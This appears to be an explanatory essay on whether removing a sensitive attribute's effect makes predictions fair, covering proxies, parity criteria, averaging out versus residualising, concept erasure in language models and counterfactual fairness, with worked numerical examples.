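# Does removing the effect of a sensitive attribute make a decision fair?

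## The question and the terms it needs

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on statistical predictions treat people justly, and of how to change the predictions when they do not. For example, lenders predict who will repay a loan, employers predict who will do a job well, and universities predict who will pass. Some methods try to remove the influence of race, sex, disability or a similar trait from these predictions before anyone acts on them. People disagree, for both statistical and moral reasons, about whether the resulting decisions are fair.

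In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The data included each student's race, sex, college grades, law school entrance exam score and average first-year grade. A school would like to predict that first-year grade when someone applies. The researchers argue that race and sex have affected all the academic measures through social circumstances that no applicant chose. They therefore predicted exam scores and college grades from race and sex alone, subtracted these predictions from each student's actual marks, and used the remainders to forecast the first-year grade. These forecasts were slightly less accurate, with a typical error of 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the information, including race and sex.

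What has the school achieved? It has a forecast from which the average influence of race and sex has gone. It has not yet admitted anybody. The arithmetic leaves open whether Black and white applicants will now get in at the same rate and whether the people who get in will do well. It also leaves open whether the gap in marks was an injustice to correct or a real difference in preparation that the school ought to know about. (It could be both.)

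A sensitive attribute, written A in the formulas, is a trait that a decision is not supposed to depend on. Lawyers and many computer scientists call it a "protected attribute". Regression fits an equation that predicts one quantity from others, usually by choosing the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. A person's residual is their actual value minus the predicted one. If a regression uses race and sex to predict a college grade average of 3.1 for a student, and her actual average is 3.4, her residual is 0.3.

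A causal model is more ambitious than a regression. It is a diagram, with an equation for each variable, that specifies which variables produce which. For college grades in the law school case, the equation is

grade = constant + effect of race + effect of sex + ε

A regression can estimate the numbers in the equation. Reading the equation causally adds the claim that the student's grade would have differed by exactly the estimated amount if her race had been different. The last term, ε, stands for background factors (U), which affect a person's traits but are unobserved and not caused by the sensitive attribute. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, so the choice among them rests partly on judgement. They need the causal reading because their proposed criterion, counterfactual fairness, requires that the prediction for a person would have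 the same distribution if their sensitive attribute had been different.

The school first computes a prediction (Ŷ) for an applicant, then makes a decision (D), which is 1 for an offer and 0 for a refusal. The later outcome (Y) is what happens afterwards, such as the grade she earns. Protecting one of these variables means ensuring that the sensitive attribute (A) does not influence it, in a sense of "influence" that has to be specified. Protecting the prediction does not protect the decision, because a dean can still set a different cut-off for each group.

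### Leaving the attribute out

Computer scientists use the term "fairness through unawareness" for the obvious remedy of deleting race and sex from the inputs and training the model on what remains. This is easy to apply and check, but it mostly fails because some of the permitted variables are proxies, meaning they carry information about the sensitive attribute.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the standard example of a bank whose twenty years of loan records contain nothing about skin colour. People from one postcode have often defaulted, so the bank's model marks down everyone who lives there. If the postcode is segregated, the decision depends indirectly on skin colour. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such ways of predicting A from other inputs "redundant encodings". Inputs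 that each reveal little about A can still predict it in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a browsing history, whose entries together can disclose a person's gender. With enough such inputs, a model trained without A can compute almost the same thing as a model trained with it.

Omitting a sensitive attribute from a model fails more badly the more that attribute affects the model's other inputs. Kusner and colleagues used their causal model to simulate law students with race or sex switched. The forecasts of a model that omitted both attributes changed when race was switched but hardly changed when sex was, because sex had little effect on grades and exam scores.

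Deciding what counts as a proxy is difficult. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, writing as an employee of the lender Upstart, starts from proxy capacity, the extent to which one can reconstruct group membership from an input. An input that is 1 for a few members of a group and 0 for everyone else correlates only weakly with membership overall, but a value of 1 identifies a member for certain, and a flexible model can single those people out. Sharma therefore tests the most revealing region of each input and requires the same strength of evidence whatever the size of the group. A fixed threshold would require stronger evidence for smaller groups. If a lender flagged only values whose holders were at least 95% group members, a value would have to be 19 times as common inside the group as outside for a group that makes up half the population, and about 614 times as common for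 a group that makes up 3%, so small groups would get very little protection. Even with Sharma's test, someone must still decide which proxies to tolerate. Sharma acknowledges that credit scores differ between demographic groups, and lenders keep using them because the industry considers them acceptable.

Leaving out the sensitive attribute can also create a disparity where none existed. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer whose aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. People of one race like red cars too, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. In the simplest version, the taste for red is X = A + U, where A is race, coded as 0 or 1, and U is aggressiveness, and accident risk Y equals U. A regression without A predicts risk by multiplying X by Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(A)), where Var is the variance. With two groups of equal size and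 a variance of 1 for U, that factor is 0.8. Drivers with A = 1 then get a predicted risk 0.8 higher on average than other drivers, for the same actual risk. The insurer needs to know race to avoid charging for it, because a regression that includes both X and A can compute U as X − A and predict the risk exactly.

Finally, an institution that is barred from using A can change what other information it uses. *Test-Optional Admissions* (2023) models a college that wants more minority students than a race-blind rule would give it. When the college can consider race, it prefers to require test scores. Under a ban like the one the US Supreme Court imposed in June 2023, it may do better by ignoring the scores altogether. The result comes from a mathematical model, and real colleges have other reasons for their testing policies, but it suggests that banning the use of race may also change the rest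 of the admissions procedure.

### Two meanings of "equal outcomes"

If deleting A guarantees so little, one can look at the results instead and ask for some equality between groups. Most of the argument has concerned three criteria. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires that the same share of each group get a favourable decision:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

(Applied to predictions, it requires the whole distribution of Ŷ to be the same in each group.) Equality of true positive rates requires that, among the people who would go on to succeed, the same share of each group get a favourable decision:

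P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Calibration requires that people with the same prediction go on to succeed equally often, whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = r, A = b)

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 60 in the first and 30 in the second would repay. With perfect foresight, the lender could make exactly those loans. True positive rates would be equal, since everyone who would repay gets a loan, but statistical parity would fail, since the approval rates would be 60% and 30%. If the lender instead makes 45 loans in each group, parity holds, but 15 applicants in the first group who would repay are refused, and 15 in the second receive loans they will not repay. Hardt and colleagues object to parity because it forbids even a perfect predictor whenever repayment rates differ between groups. They add that parity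 permits a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match.

Either of the lender's policies could be called "equal outcomes". If each group gets 45 loans, the decision rates are equal, but a third of the second group's borrowers default and none of the first group's do. If the first group gets 60 loans and the second gets 30, every borrower repays, so borrowers' later outcomes are equal but the decision rates are not. Much of the dispute about removing A comes from people meaning different things by "equal outcomes".

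It is easy to mistake a past decision for an outcome. Hardt and colleagues give not defaulting on a loan, admission to a college and promotion at work as examples of an "advantaged" outcome. A borrower repays a loan after the decision to lend, but admission and promotion are themselves decisions. If Y is past admission, equal true positive rates mean only that the model reproduces the old admissions, including their prejudices, equally well for every group. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes how St George's Hospital Medical School automated its screening of applicants using records of earlier manual screening. The human screeners had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which non-native speakers made more often. The automated system came to associate race, birthplace and address with rejection, and continued to do so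 after the applicants' English had improved.

### The older quarrel about tests

Psychologists had most of these ideas fifty years ago. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in American employment and education, they came under pressure to say whether their tests discriminated. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for a subgroup if it led to consistent errors in predicting that subgroup's later performance. She compared Black and white students at three integrated colleges and found no significant difference in the prediction equations at two of them. At the third, the predictions for Black students were too high. R. L. Thorndike argued in 1971 that accurate prediction was not enough, and that groups should be selected in the same ratio as their success rates. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their selection rates should also be in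 the ratio 50 to 80. Cole then proposed, in *Bias in Selection*, that applicants who could succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group. This is equality of true positive rates, which Hardt and colleagues proposed some four decades later.

Richard Darlington, also in 1971, compared the rival definitions by how strongly each would allow group membership A to correlate with a test score T, given r(A,Y) and r(T,Y), the correlations of A and T with later performance Y. Two of his definitions use partial correlation, the correlation left between two quantities after regression has removed the part of each that a third predicts. The numbers in the last column are for r(A,Y) = 0.2 and r(T,Y) = 0.5.

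| Definition of a fair test | Permitted correlation of A with T | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Given the score, group has no partial correlation with performance (Cleary) | r(A,Y) / r(T,Y) | 0.4 |
| Group correlates equally with score and performance (Thorndike) | r(A,Y) | 0.2 |
| Given performance, group has no partial correlation with the score | r(A,Y) × r(T,Y) | 0.1 |
| Group has no correlation with the score | 0 | 0 |

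Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, caution that the match with Cleary's definition seems to need normally distributed variables. As the test becomes less predictive, Cleary's definition allows a larger group difference, while the definition in the third row allows a smaller one. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or group and performance are uncorrelated. The bottom row is close to today's statistical parity, and it is also what the law school gets when it forecasts from residuals. According to Cole, Darlington rejected all four definitions. He thought that selectors should state openly how much extra weight they gave to admitting members of a group, and then build that number into the prediction.

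Research on such definitions largely stopped after 1976, with nobody able to show which was right. In 1981 the US employment service nevertheless began converting each person's test score into a percentile within their own ethnic group, which gives every group the same distribution of scores. Congress banned this in 1991. Computer scientists revived the academic debate in the 2010s, and it became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica accused the score of racial bias because its error rates differed by race, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was calibrated (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*). Mathematicians then showed that no score can meet both standards except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal reoffending rates.

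### Four answers

In bringing causal methods to this debate, Loftus and colleagues made a moral argument for removal. They hold that it is unfair for people to fare differently because of factors outside their control, so designers should minimise the causal influence of attributes such as perceived race or place of birth. If they are right, and if the school's causal model is correct (which is a big assumption), then fairness requires removal and the law school has done its duty.

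Another answer is that the school has only achieved statistical parity indirectly. Once nothing in the forecast depends on A, the forecast should have the same distribution in every group. The school could have required that directly, without a diagram or considering what would have happened to a student of another race. Removing the effect of A would then be open to the same objections as parity, including the lender's 15 bad loans.

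Someone can also accept that removal works and still think it leaves injustice in place. In 1973 the graduate school at Berkeley admitted 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. Within departments the rates were about the same, but women had tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. The admissions decisions may have been unbiased, but the researchers who studied them thought that upbringing and education had steered women towards crowded and badly funded fields. As Loftus and colleagues point out, no adjustment to the decisions addresses that.

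The remaining answer is that removing the attribute's effect addresses the wrong question. Flaugher (1973), in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, observed that one can use a biased test fairly and an unbiased test unfairly, so fairness depends on how the score is used, not on the score itself. Other critics in the 1970s complained that the search for a fair statistic hid the real task of finding "some rational basis for providing compensatory treatment for the disadvantaged". A more radical version of the complaint is that race affects where a person grows up, which school she attends and how teachers treat her, so it may be unclear who "the same applicant, but of another race" would be.

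## Two ways to remove a sensitive effect, and the different results they give

There are two common ways to remove the effect of A, though people who give these four answers usually talk as if there were only one. Both start from the same regression and use the same slope, but they can rank the same two applicants in opposite orders. This is easiest to see with invented data, because we know exactly how the data were produced.

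### The admissions example

Suppose a university has two equally large groups of applicants, coded A = 0 and A = 1. It has one exam mark, X, for each applicant, and it wants to predict Y, the grade that the applicant would earn in the first year. The numbers come from two equations:

X = 70 − 10A + U

Y = 30 + 0.5X − 4A + noise

The background factor U has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. Members of group 1 therefore get 10 fewer marks on average, and they also earn 4 points less in the first year than members of group 0 who got the same mark. This could be because they have to take paid work during term or because lecturers mark them down, and the equations fit either explanation. The university admits everyone with a predicted grade of at least 62.

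With enough data, a regression on X and A recovers the second equation. Call its result the full prediction. A regression that leaves A out gives 22.8 + 0.58X instead, the "unaware" prediction. The slope is higher because a high mark is now evidence of two things: that the applicant is well prepared, and that she probably belongs to group 0, whose members earn 4 points more. The increase is

−4 × Cov(X, A) / Var(X) = −4 × (−2.5 / 125) = 0.08

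where Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. So X is a proxy for A, and 0.08 is the size of the proxy effect.

### The same slope, but different predictions

We can recover the slope of 0.5 either by including A in the regression or by partialling it out, which means regressing X on A and then regressing Y on the applicants' residuals alone. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem guarantees that the two slopes are identical.

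The proof is short. Write the regression on both variables as Y = a + bX + cA + e. Least squares makes the error e uncorrelated with X and with A. Let X̃ be the residual from regressing X on A, which is uncorrelated with A for the same reason. Then

Cov(Y, X̃) = b Cov(X, X̃) + c Cov(A, X̃) + Cov(e, X̃) = b Var(X̃)

because the last two covariances are zero and Cov(X, X̃) equals Var(X̃). The slope of Y on X̃ is Cov(Y, X̃) / Var(X̃), which is b. In the admissions example X̃ is simply U, and the slope is 50 / 100 = 0.5.

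The theorem covers the slope and nothing else. To predict a grade, the university still has to decide what to multiply by 0.5. If it averages out, it uses the applicant's actual mark and gives everyone the same value of A, here the mean of 0.5:

30 + 0.5X − 4 × 0.5 = 28 + 0.5X

If it residualises, it uses only the part of the mark that A does not predict, and adds this to the overall mean grade:

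60.5 + 0.5U

Replacing X with 70 − 10A + U turns the averaged prediction into 63 − 5A + 0.5U. The 5A term is the 10-mark gap between the groups multiplied by the slope. Averaging out keeps this term, but residualising removes it.

For example, applicant P belongs to group 1 and got 66 marks, 6 above her group's average. Applicant Q belongs to group 0 and got 70, which is his group's average.

| Prediction | Formula | Gap between group means | Admitted, A = 0 / A = 1 | P | Q |
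|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30 + 0.5X − 4A | 9 | 73% / 12% | 59 | 65 |
| Unaware | 22.8 + 0.58X | 5.8 | 60% / 22% | 61.1 | 63.4 |
| Averaged | 28 + 0.5X | 5 | 58% / 21% | 61 | 63 |
| Residualised | 60.5 + 0.5U | 0 | 38% / 38% | 63.5 | 60.5 |

The university admits Q and refuses P on every prediction except the residualised one, which ranks P above Q. Compared with deleting A, averaging out narrows the gap in mean predictions by less than a point and slightly lowers group 1's admission rate at this cut-off.

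Under the equations, P would earn 59 on average if the university admitted them, and Q would earn 65. The averaged prediction is 2 points too high for P and 2 points too low for Q, while the residualised prediction is wrong by 4.5 points for both. Anyone who prefers the residualised prediction has to argue either that the university should not act on the real difference in expected grades or that the grades themselves are unjust.

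### What averaging out removes

The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor developed this procedure in 2011. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, recommend it for predicting which defendants will miss a court date if released before trial. In their invented data on 100 defendants, a criminal record adds 70.7 percentage points to the predicted risk when the regression omits race, and 54.1 points when it includes race. The 16.6-point difference is a proxy effect, which arises because defendants with a record are more often Black, and Black defendants in these data miss court more often.

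Averaging out uses the weight of 54.1. The mean predicted risk is then 37% for white defendants and 64% for Black defendants, compared with 32% and 67% when the regression omits race. Most of the gap remains because a larger share of the Black defendants have a record. Yang and Dobbie call the result race-neutral, although they say the difference in records could reflect discriminatory policing. Their name for the method, the "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm, is a little misleading, because the regression removes the effect of race from the weights but the prediction still uses each defendant's actual record.

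The analyst must also choose which value of A to give everyone. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, imagines a society that pays people 1000 a month plus 100 for each year of education, but pays immigrants 500 less. With data on ten people, half of them immigrants, a regression on education alone gives a salary of 602 plus 128 per year of education. This formula pays people with little education too little and people with a lot of education too much, and immigrants in this society tend to have less education. Including ethnicity in the regression recovers the true equation, and the analyst can then replace the ethnicity term with a constant. The constant should be 0 if natives' pay is right, or −500 if immigrants' pay is right and natives get an undeserved bonus. Žliobaitė suggests the weighted average, here −250.

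The constant makes no difference if the university has a fixed number of places, since it moves every prediction equally. With a fixed cut-off it matters a great deal. If the university treats all applicants as members of group 0, it admits 73% of group 0 and 34% of group 1. If it treats them all as members of group 1, it admits 42% and 12%. (Yang and Dobbie's second proposal, to fit the equation on white people only and then apply it to everybody, amounts in the admissions example to treating everyone as a member of group 0.)

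Averaging out also works for models that are not straight lines. If m(x, a) is a model's prediction for someone with mark x and attribute a, the averaged prediction is

Σₐ m(x, a) P(a)

where P(a) is the share of the population with attribute a. For P, the university runs the model once as if she belonged to group 0, which gives 63, and once as if she belonged to group 1, which gives 59. The average is 61.

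If the weights are instead P(a | x), the share of each group among people with a given mark, the sum is the best possible prediction from the mark alone, which an unaware model approximates. The mark then acts as a proxy for group. Among applicants with 45 marks, 88% belong to group 1, so the unaware prediction subtracts about 88% of the 4-point penalty from all of them, including those in group 0. They get about 49, whereas averaging out gives them 50.5. At the top of the range, applicants from group 1 gain because their marks are more typical of group 0.

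### The red car, where averaging out makes things worse

Averaging out can also create the unfairness it is supposed to cure. Take Kusner and colleagues' red car case again, with X as the taste for red cars and U as aggressiveness, but give each influence its own coefficient:

X = αA + βU

Y = γU

Solving the first equation for U and substituting it into the second gives

Y = (γ/β)X − (γα/β)A

An ordinary regression on X and A gives these two coefficients, and its prediction is exactly γU. The insurer needs the term in A because it cancels the part of X that comes from race.

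Now let the insurer average out, with Ā as the mean of A. The prediction becomes

(γ/β)X − (γα/β)Ā = γU + (γα/β)(A − Ā)

The insurer has removed the correction for race but kept the input that race affects. Drivers with A = 1 therefore get a predicted risk that is higher by γα/β for the same behaviour. In the simplest version, where all three coefficients equal 1, the surcharge is 1, compared with 0.8 when the insurer simply deletes race. Residualising leaves βU as the input, with a slope of γ/β, so the prediction is γU, the same as in the full regression.

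Unlike in the admissions example, the group gap in X here doesn't affect the outcome. We assumed that the 10 marks group 1 loses in the exam lower its first-year grades by 5 points, whereas the part of a taste for red that comes from race has nothing to do with accidents. An exam whose questions happened to favour one group would resemble the red car example, because equally able people from different groups would get different marks, and correcting those marks would require knowing each person's group.

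We cannot always tell the two situations apart from the data. The admissions data would look the same if the exam mark had no effect on anything and the grade were 65 − 9A + 0.5U plus noise. The whole 9-point gap would then come from A by routes other than the exam, so the exam would not justify keeping 5 points of it. Choosing between averaging out and residualising therefore requires an assumption about causes, or at least about which inputs deserve to count.

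### Legitimate and suspect variables

Johnson, Foster and Stine (2016), in *Impartial Predictive Modeling*, turn this choice into a way of sorting inputs as sensitive, legitimate or suspect. Race and sex are sensitive. An input is legitimate if its association with the sensitive attribute is benign, for example if some communities value education more and their children stay at school longer. It is suspect if the association comes from social restrictions, for example if universities used to turn one group away. Their standard example of a suspect input is a person's address.

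They average out when all the inputs are legitimate and residualise when all of them are suspect. A lender with both kinds can residualise the suspect input, address, and leave the legitimate one, education, as it is. They connect averaging out with formal equality of opportunity, under which anyone may apply and the best qualified succeed, and residualising with substantive equality of opportunity, which also requires that everyone has had a genuine chance to become qualified.

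They complain that earlier researchers checked only whether the groups came out equal and never looked at what happened to individuals. To show why this matters, they invent 1,000 borrowers in two groups, s− and s+. Most of s− have little education and most of s+ have a lot. These are the predicted chances of default:

| Prediction | Low education, s− | Low education, s+ | High education, s− | High education, s+ |
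|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (also the actual rates) | 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Group left out | 47.5% | 47.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Averaged | 45.5% | 45.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Residualised | 39% | 53.5% | 9% | 23.5% |

At each level of education, members of s+ repay more reliably than members of s−, yet the residualised predictions make members of s+ look much riskier. Johnson and colleagues accept that this appears to discriminate against s+. They think it makes sense only to someone who believes that the structure of society causes the groups' difference in education. On that view, a highly educated member of s− has come further than a highly educated member of s+, and the residual measures that distance. They compare this to American universities that judge applicants' test scores against those of other applicants from the same region, partly because states spend different amounts on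 schools.

Johnson and colleagues treat whether education is legitimate or suspect as a question for causal inference, social science and ethics. They say Finnish children can expect similar schooling wherever they live, while American schools vary widely, so the same variable might be legitimate in Finland and suspect in the United States. I think most real inputs are harder to classify. If half of an education gap came from family preferences and half from exclusion, averaging out would remove too little and residualising would remove too much.

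Their 2022 revision, *Impartial Predictive Modeling and the Use of Proxy Variables*, adds that defining fairness precisely requires observing every relevant variable. With partial data, a regression gives a conservative estimate of the fair prediction.

### Equal averages, equal distributions and lost accuracy

Subtracting group averages makes the averages equal, but it doesn't always make admission rates equal. The rates are equal in the admissions example because U has the same distribution in both groups. If U instead had a standard deviation of 5 in group 1 and still 10 in group 0, the mean residualised prediction would be 60.5 in each group, but the university would admit 38% of group 0 and 27% of group 1, because fewer members of group 1 would be far enough above the average.

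Lum and Johndrow (2016), in *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms*, deal with this by making the whole distribution the same for every group. They find a person's percentile within her own group and replace her value with the one at the same percentile of the whole population. If her mark is higher than those of 80% of her group, she gets the mark that is higher than 80% of all marks. The US employment service's percentile scores worked in much the same way.

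When there are several inputs, adjusting each one separately is not enough, because two inputs can each be independent of race while their combination still reveals it. Lum and Johndrow therefore adjust the inputs in sequence, modelling each one given race and the inputs already adjusted. For counts such as the number of past offences, many people share the same value. The researchers break these ties at random, which can slightly change a person's prediction from one run to the next, so they average over many runs.

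They tried the method on defendants in Broward County, Florida, using data that ProPublica had collected for its investigation of COMPAS. They used age, sex and four counts of past offences to predict who would be re-arrested within two years. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who was re-arrested has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who was not. Random guessing would score 0.5. A model that only omitted race scored 0.71, and its predictions differed greatly between Black and white defendants. After the adjustment, the distributions of predictions for the two groups were nearly identical and the AUC was 0.72.

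This early result was encouraging because the researchers had expected to lose accuracy, but it is less clear that accuracy was the right thing to preserve. Lum and Johndrow themselves point out that American police arrest Black drug users at several times the rate of white drug users, although both groups use drugs at roughly the same rate. A model can therefore predict arrests accurately because it predicts how the police behave.

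Nor should one expect the adjustment to be free elsewhere. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, derive how much explanatory power residualising destroys. In their simplest case there is one input, whose average differs by μ between two groups and whose variance within each group is σ². A proportion p of people belong to one of the groups, and the attribute affects the outcome only through the input. The share of the explained variance that survives is

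σ² / (p(1 − p)μ² + σ²)

With the exam marks from the admissions example, this share is 100 / 125, or 80%. It would fall to 50% if the groups differed by 20 marks, and to 20% if they differed by 40. The method discards the most when the groups are furthest apart, which is also when people are most likely to want to use it.

Residualising loses more in the admissions example than this formula implies, because A also lowers grades directly. The variance of the full predictions is 45.25, of which 25 comes from U and 20.25 from the 9-point gap between the groups. Residualising keeps the 25, or 55% of the total. Lin and Booth also assume in their formula that the analyst knows everyone's group. Their paper is mainly about cases where the analyst has to infer it from other inputs, and they leave the error this adds for future work.

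### Erasing an attribute from a language model

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Activations are inputs to a prediction like any others, so researchers can use similar arithmetic to remove information about race or gender from them, a method called concept erasure.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear erasure is equivalent to a form of statistical parity in which every linear predictor has the same average output for each group. A linear predictor, f(x) = b + w·x, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to a constant, so its average for a group is b + w·(the group's average x). If two groups have the same average activations, every linear predictor therefore has the same average in both. Conversely, if every linear predictor has the same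 average in both groups, so does each predictor that copies a single activation, which means the average activations are equal. *LEACE* also proves that the groups have equal average activations exactly when no linear classifier can detect the attribute better than it could by ignoring the activations.

"Parity" in this theorem means equal averages, not equal distributions, so a cut-off can still produce unequal rates, as it did when the two groups had different spreads. A nonlinear predictor may also recover the attribute. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every such predictor without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

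To residualise an exam mark, the university has to know the applicant's group so that it can subtract the right average. LEACE needs group labels only while researchers are fitting it, and afterwards it applies one formula to everybody. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, deletes the directions that correlate with the attribute, and then undoes the rescaling. This changes the activations less than any other linear edit that achieves erasure, but it also deletes differences between individuals along those directions. If the exam mark were the only input, every applicant in the admissions example would end up with 65 marks. The method depends on the activations having thousands of dimensions, of which it deletes only a few.

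The researchers tested the erasure method on short biographies, using activations from BERT, an older language model, to predict each person's profession. They measured the gap between women and men in true positive rates, such as the share of actual nurses whom the classifier identified as nurses. Erasing gender cut the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the erased activations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees equal average scores for women and men overall, but not within each profession. An organisation that erases an attribute and then retrains its model should therefore measure the gaps again.

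Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied a related edit to hiring. They asked language models whether to interview candidates, using real résumés in which they changed only the signals of race and gender, such as the name. With a simple prompt that told the model not to discriminate, interview rates were almost the same across groups. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black over white candidates and of women over men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the commercial models they tested, changed its decision when the signal changed.

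The researchers used four open models, whose activations they could edit, and computed the average activations for each race and gender across a set of artificial scenarios. The differences between these averages gave one direction for race and another for gender. While the model was assessing a résumé, they moved its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the groups, at every layer. The differences in interview rates fell to under 1 point in most tests and stayed below 2.5 in all of them. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan had earlier tried to erase race from two smaller models, but their method removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

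The loss in performance varied by model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Mistral Small 24B fell from 79.9% to 79.8%, while Gemma-3 12B fell from 73.2% to 69.5%.

Karvonen and Marks in effect averaged out race and gender by giving every candidate the same intermediate value of each. They measured success by comparing résumés that were otherwise identical. If they had computed their averages from real applicants, the difference between the groups would also have included differences in schooling and work history, and the edit would have been closer to residualising. If a firm used their actual method and one group of applicants had less experience, it would probably still interview a smaller share of that group.

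## Whether counterfactual fairness is statistical parity under another name

Swapping the name on a résumé compares two versions of the same candidate, whereas statistical parity compares groups, whose members may differ in many other ways. Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, also compares two versions of one person, but it changes everything about them that race or sex has affected, not just the name. Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual fairness achieves anything that statistical parity does not.

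### The definition and its three steps

Write Ŷ(a) for the prediction that a person would get if their sensitive attribute were a. A prediction is counterfactually fair if, for all traits x, all values a and a′ of the attribute, and all scores y,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides of the equation concern the same people, who actually have attribute a and traits x. On the right-hand side, the causal model changes their attribute to a′.

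Working this out for applicant P takes three steps. The university first infers her background factors, U. She belongs to group 1 and got 66 marks, so the equation X = 70 − 10A + U gives U = 6. It then changes A from 1 to 0 and keeps U at 6. Finally, it recomputes everything that A affects, which raises her mark to 76.

The residualised prediction depends only on U, so it is 63.5 for both versions of P and is counterfactually fair. The other three predictions are not counterfactually fair, because the averaged prediction rises from 61 to 66, the unaware one from 61.1 to 66.9 and the full one from 59 to 68.

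Kusner and colleagues insist on comparing individuals because averages can hide unfairness. If a school marked half of its Black applicants down for their race and the other half up by the same amount, race would have no effect on average.

### Three levels of assumption

A prediction passes automatically if it uses only things that the sensitive attribute does not cause. Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to find such things, each of which assumes more than the one before and usually extracts more information:

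- Level 1 uses only observed variables that A does not affect. The analyst has to know which these are, and often there are none.
- Level 2 adds an unobserved cause, such as knowledge, and estimates which values of it are plausible for each person.
- Level 3 assumes that each trait is the effect of A plus a personal remainder, so the analyst can calculate the remainder exactly.

"Counterfactual Fairness" could not use Level 1 in its law school experiment, because it treats every academic measure as affected by race and sex. For Level 2, it assumes that each student has an amount of knowledge, K, which is independent of race and sex, and that college grades, exam scores and first-year grades each depend on K, race, sex and chance. Each student's first-year grade was then predicted from an estimate of their K. Level 3 used residualising. All the models were fitted on 80% of the students and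 tested on the rest.

| Model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Full (all the information) | 0.873 |
| Unaware (race and sex left out) | 0.894 |
| Knowledge model (Level 2) | 0.929 |
| Residual model (Level 3) | 0.918 |

Leaving out race and sex raised the error by 0.021, and residualising raised it by another 0.024. The error measures how far the forecasts were from grades that the researchers consider biased, so a fair model should do somewhat worse. The experiment could not show that the models got anyone's counterfactual grades right, because the knowledge model itself generated the simulated students with race or sex switched.

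### The argument that the two criteria are equivalent

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to demographic parity, a much simpler criterion. They start from the requirement that background factors be independent of the sensitive attribute, since otherwise a person's supposed merit would itself depend on race or sex.

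They first prove that every counterfactually fair prediction satisfies parity. Averaging the definition over the traits of everyone in group 1 shows that the group's predictions must keep the same distribution when the model moves everyone in it to group 0. After the move, the predictions depend only on the background factors. These have the same distribution in both groups, so the predictions have the same distribution as those for the real group 0. The two groups' actual predictions therefore have the same distribution, which is parity. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic had independently proved a version of this a few months earlier in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (2022).

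Rosenblatt and Witter prove that any prediction satisfying statistical parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial change. They call the prediction's output U and define a new predictor that returns U. Parity makes U independent of the sensitive attribute A, and the new predictor ignores A, so changing A cannot change its output. A university could do this by declaring that each applicant's percentile within her own group is her ability.

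They also tried six algorithms on the law school data, with four groups defined by race and sex. Two of the six simply adjust the full model's predictions, without a causal model. One standardises each prediction within the person's group, and the other matches percentiles, as Lum and Johndrow did with inputs. In the table, the p-value is the probability of seeing group differences at least this large if the predictions had the same distribution in every group.

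| Algorithm | Typical error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.881 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| Unaware | 0.933 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Knowledge model | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| Residual model | 0.908 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Standardised within group | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Percentile within group | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The knowledge model and the two simple adjustments all appear to satisfy parity, though a high p-value means only that the test found no difference. The adjustments have smaller errors and need far less computation, so they are the better choice if parity is the causal model's only benefit.

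The residual model clearly fails parity, although it is counterfactually fair under its own assumptions. Rosenblatt and Witter traced the failure to the residuals, whose distributions still differed between groups. The proof that counterfactual fairness implies parity therefore depends on an assumption that real data can violate.

### Order within a group

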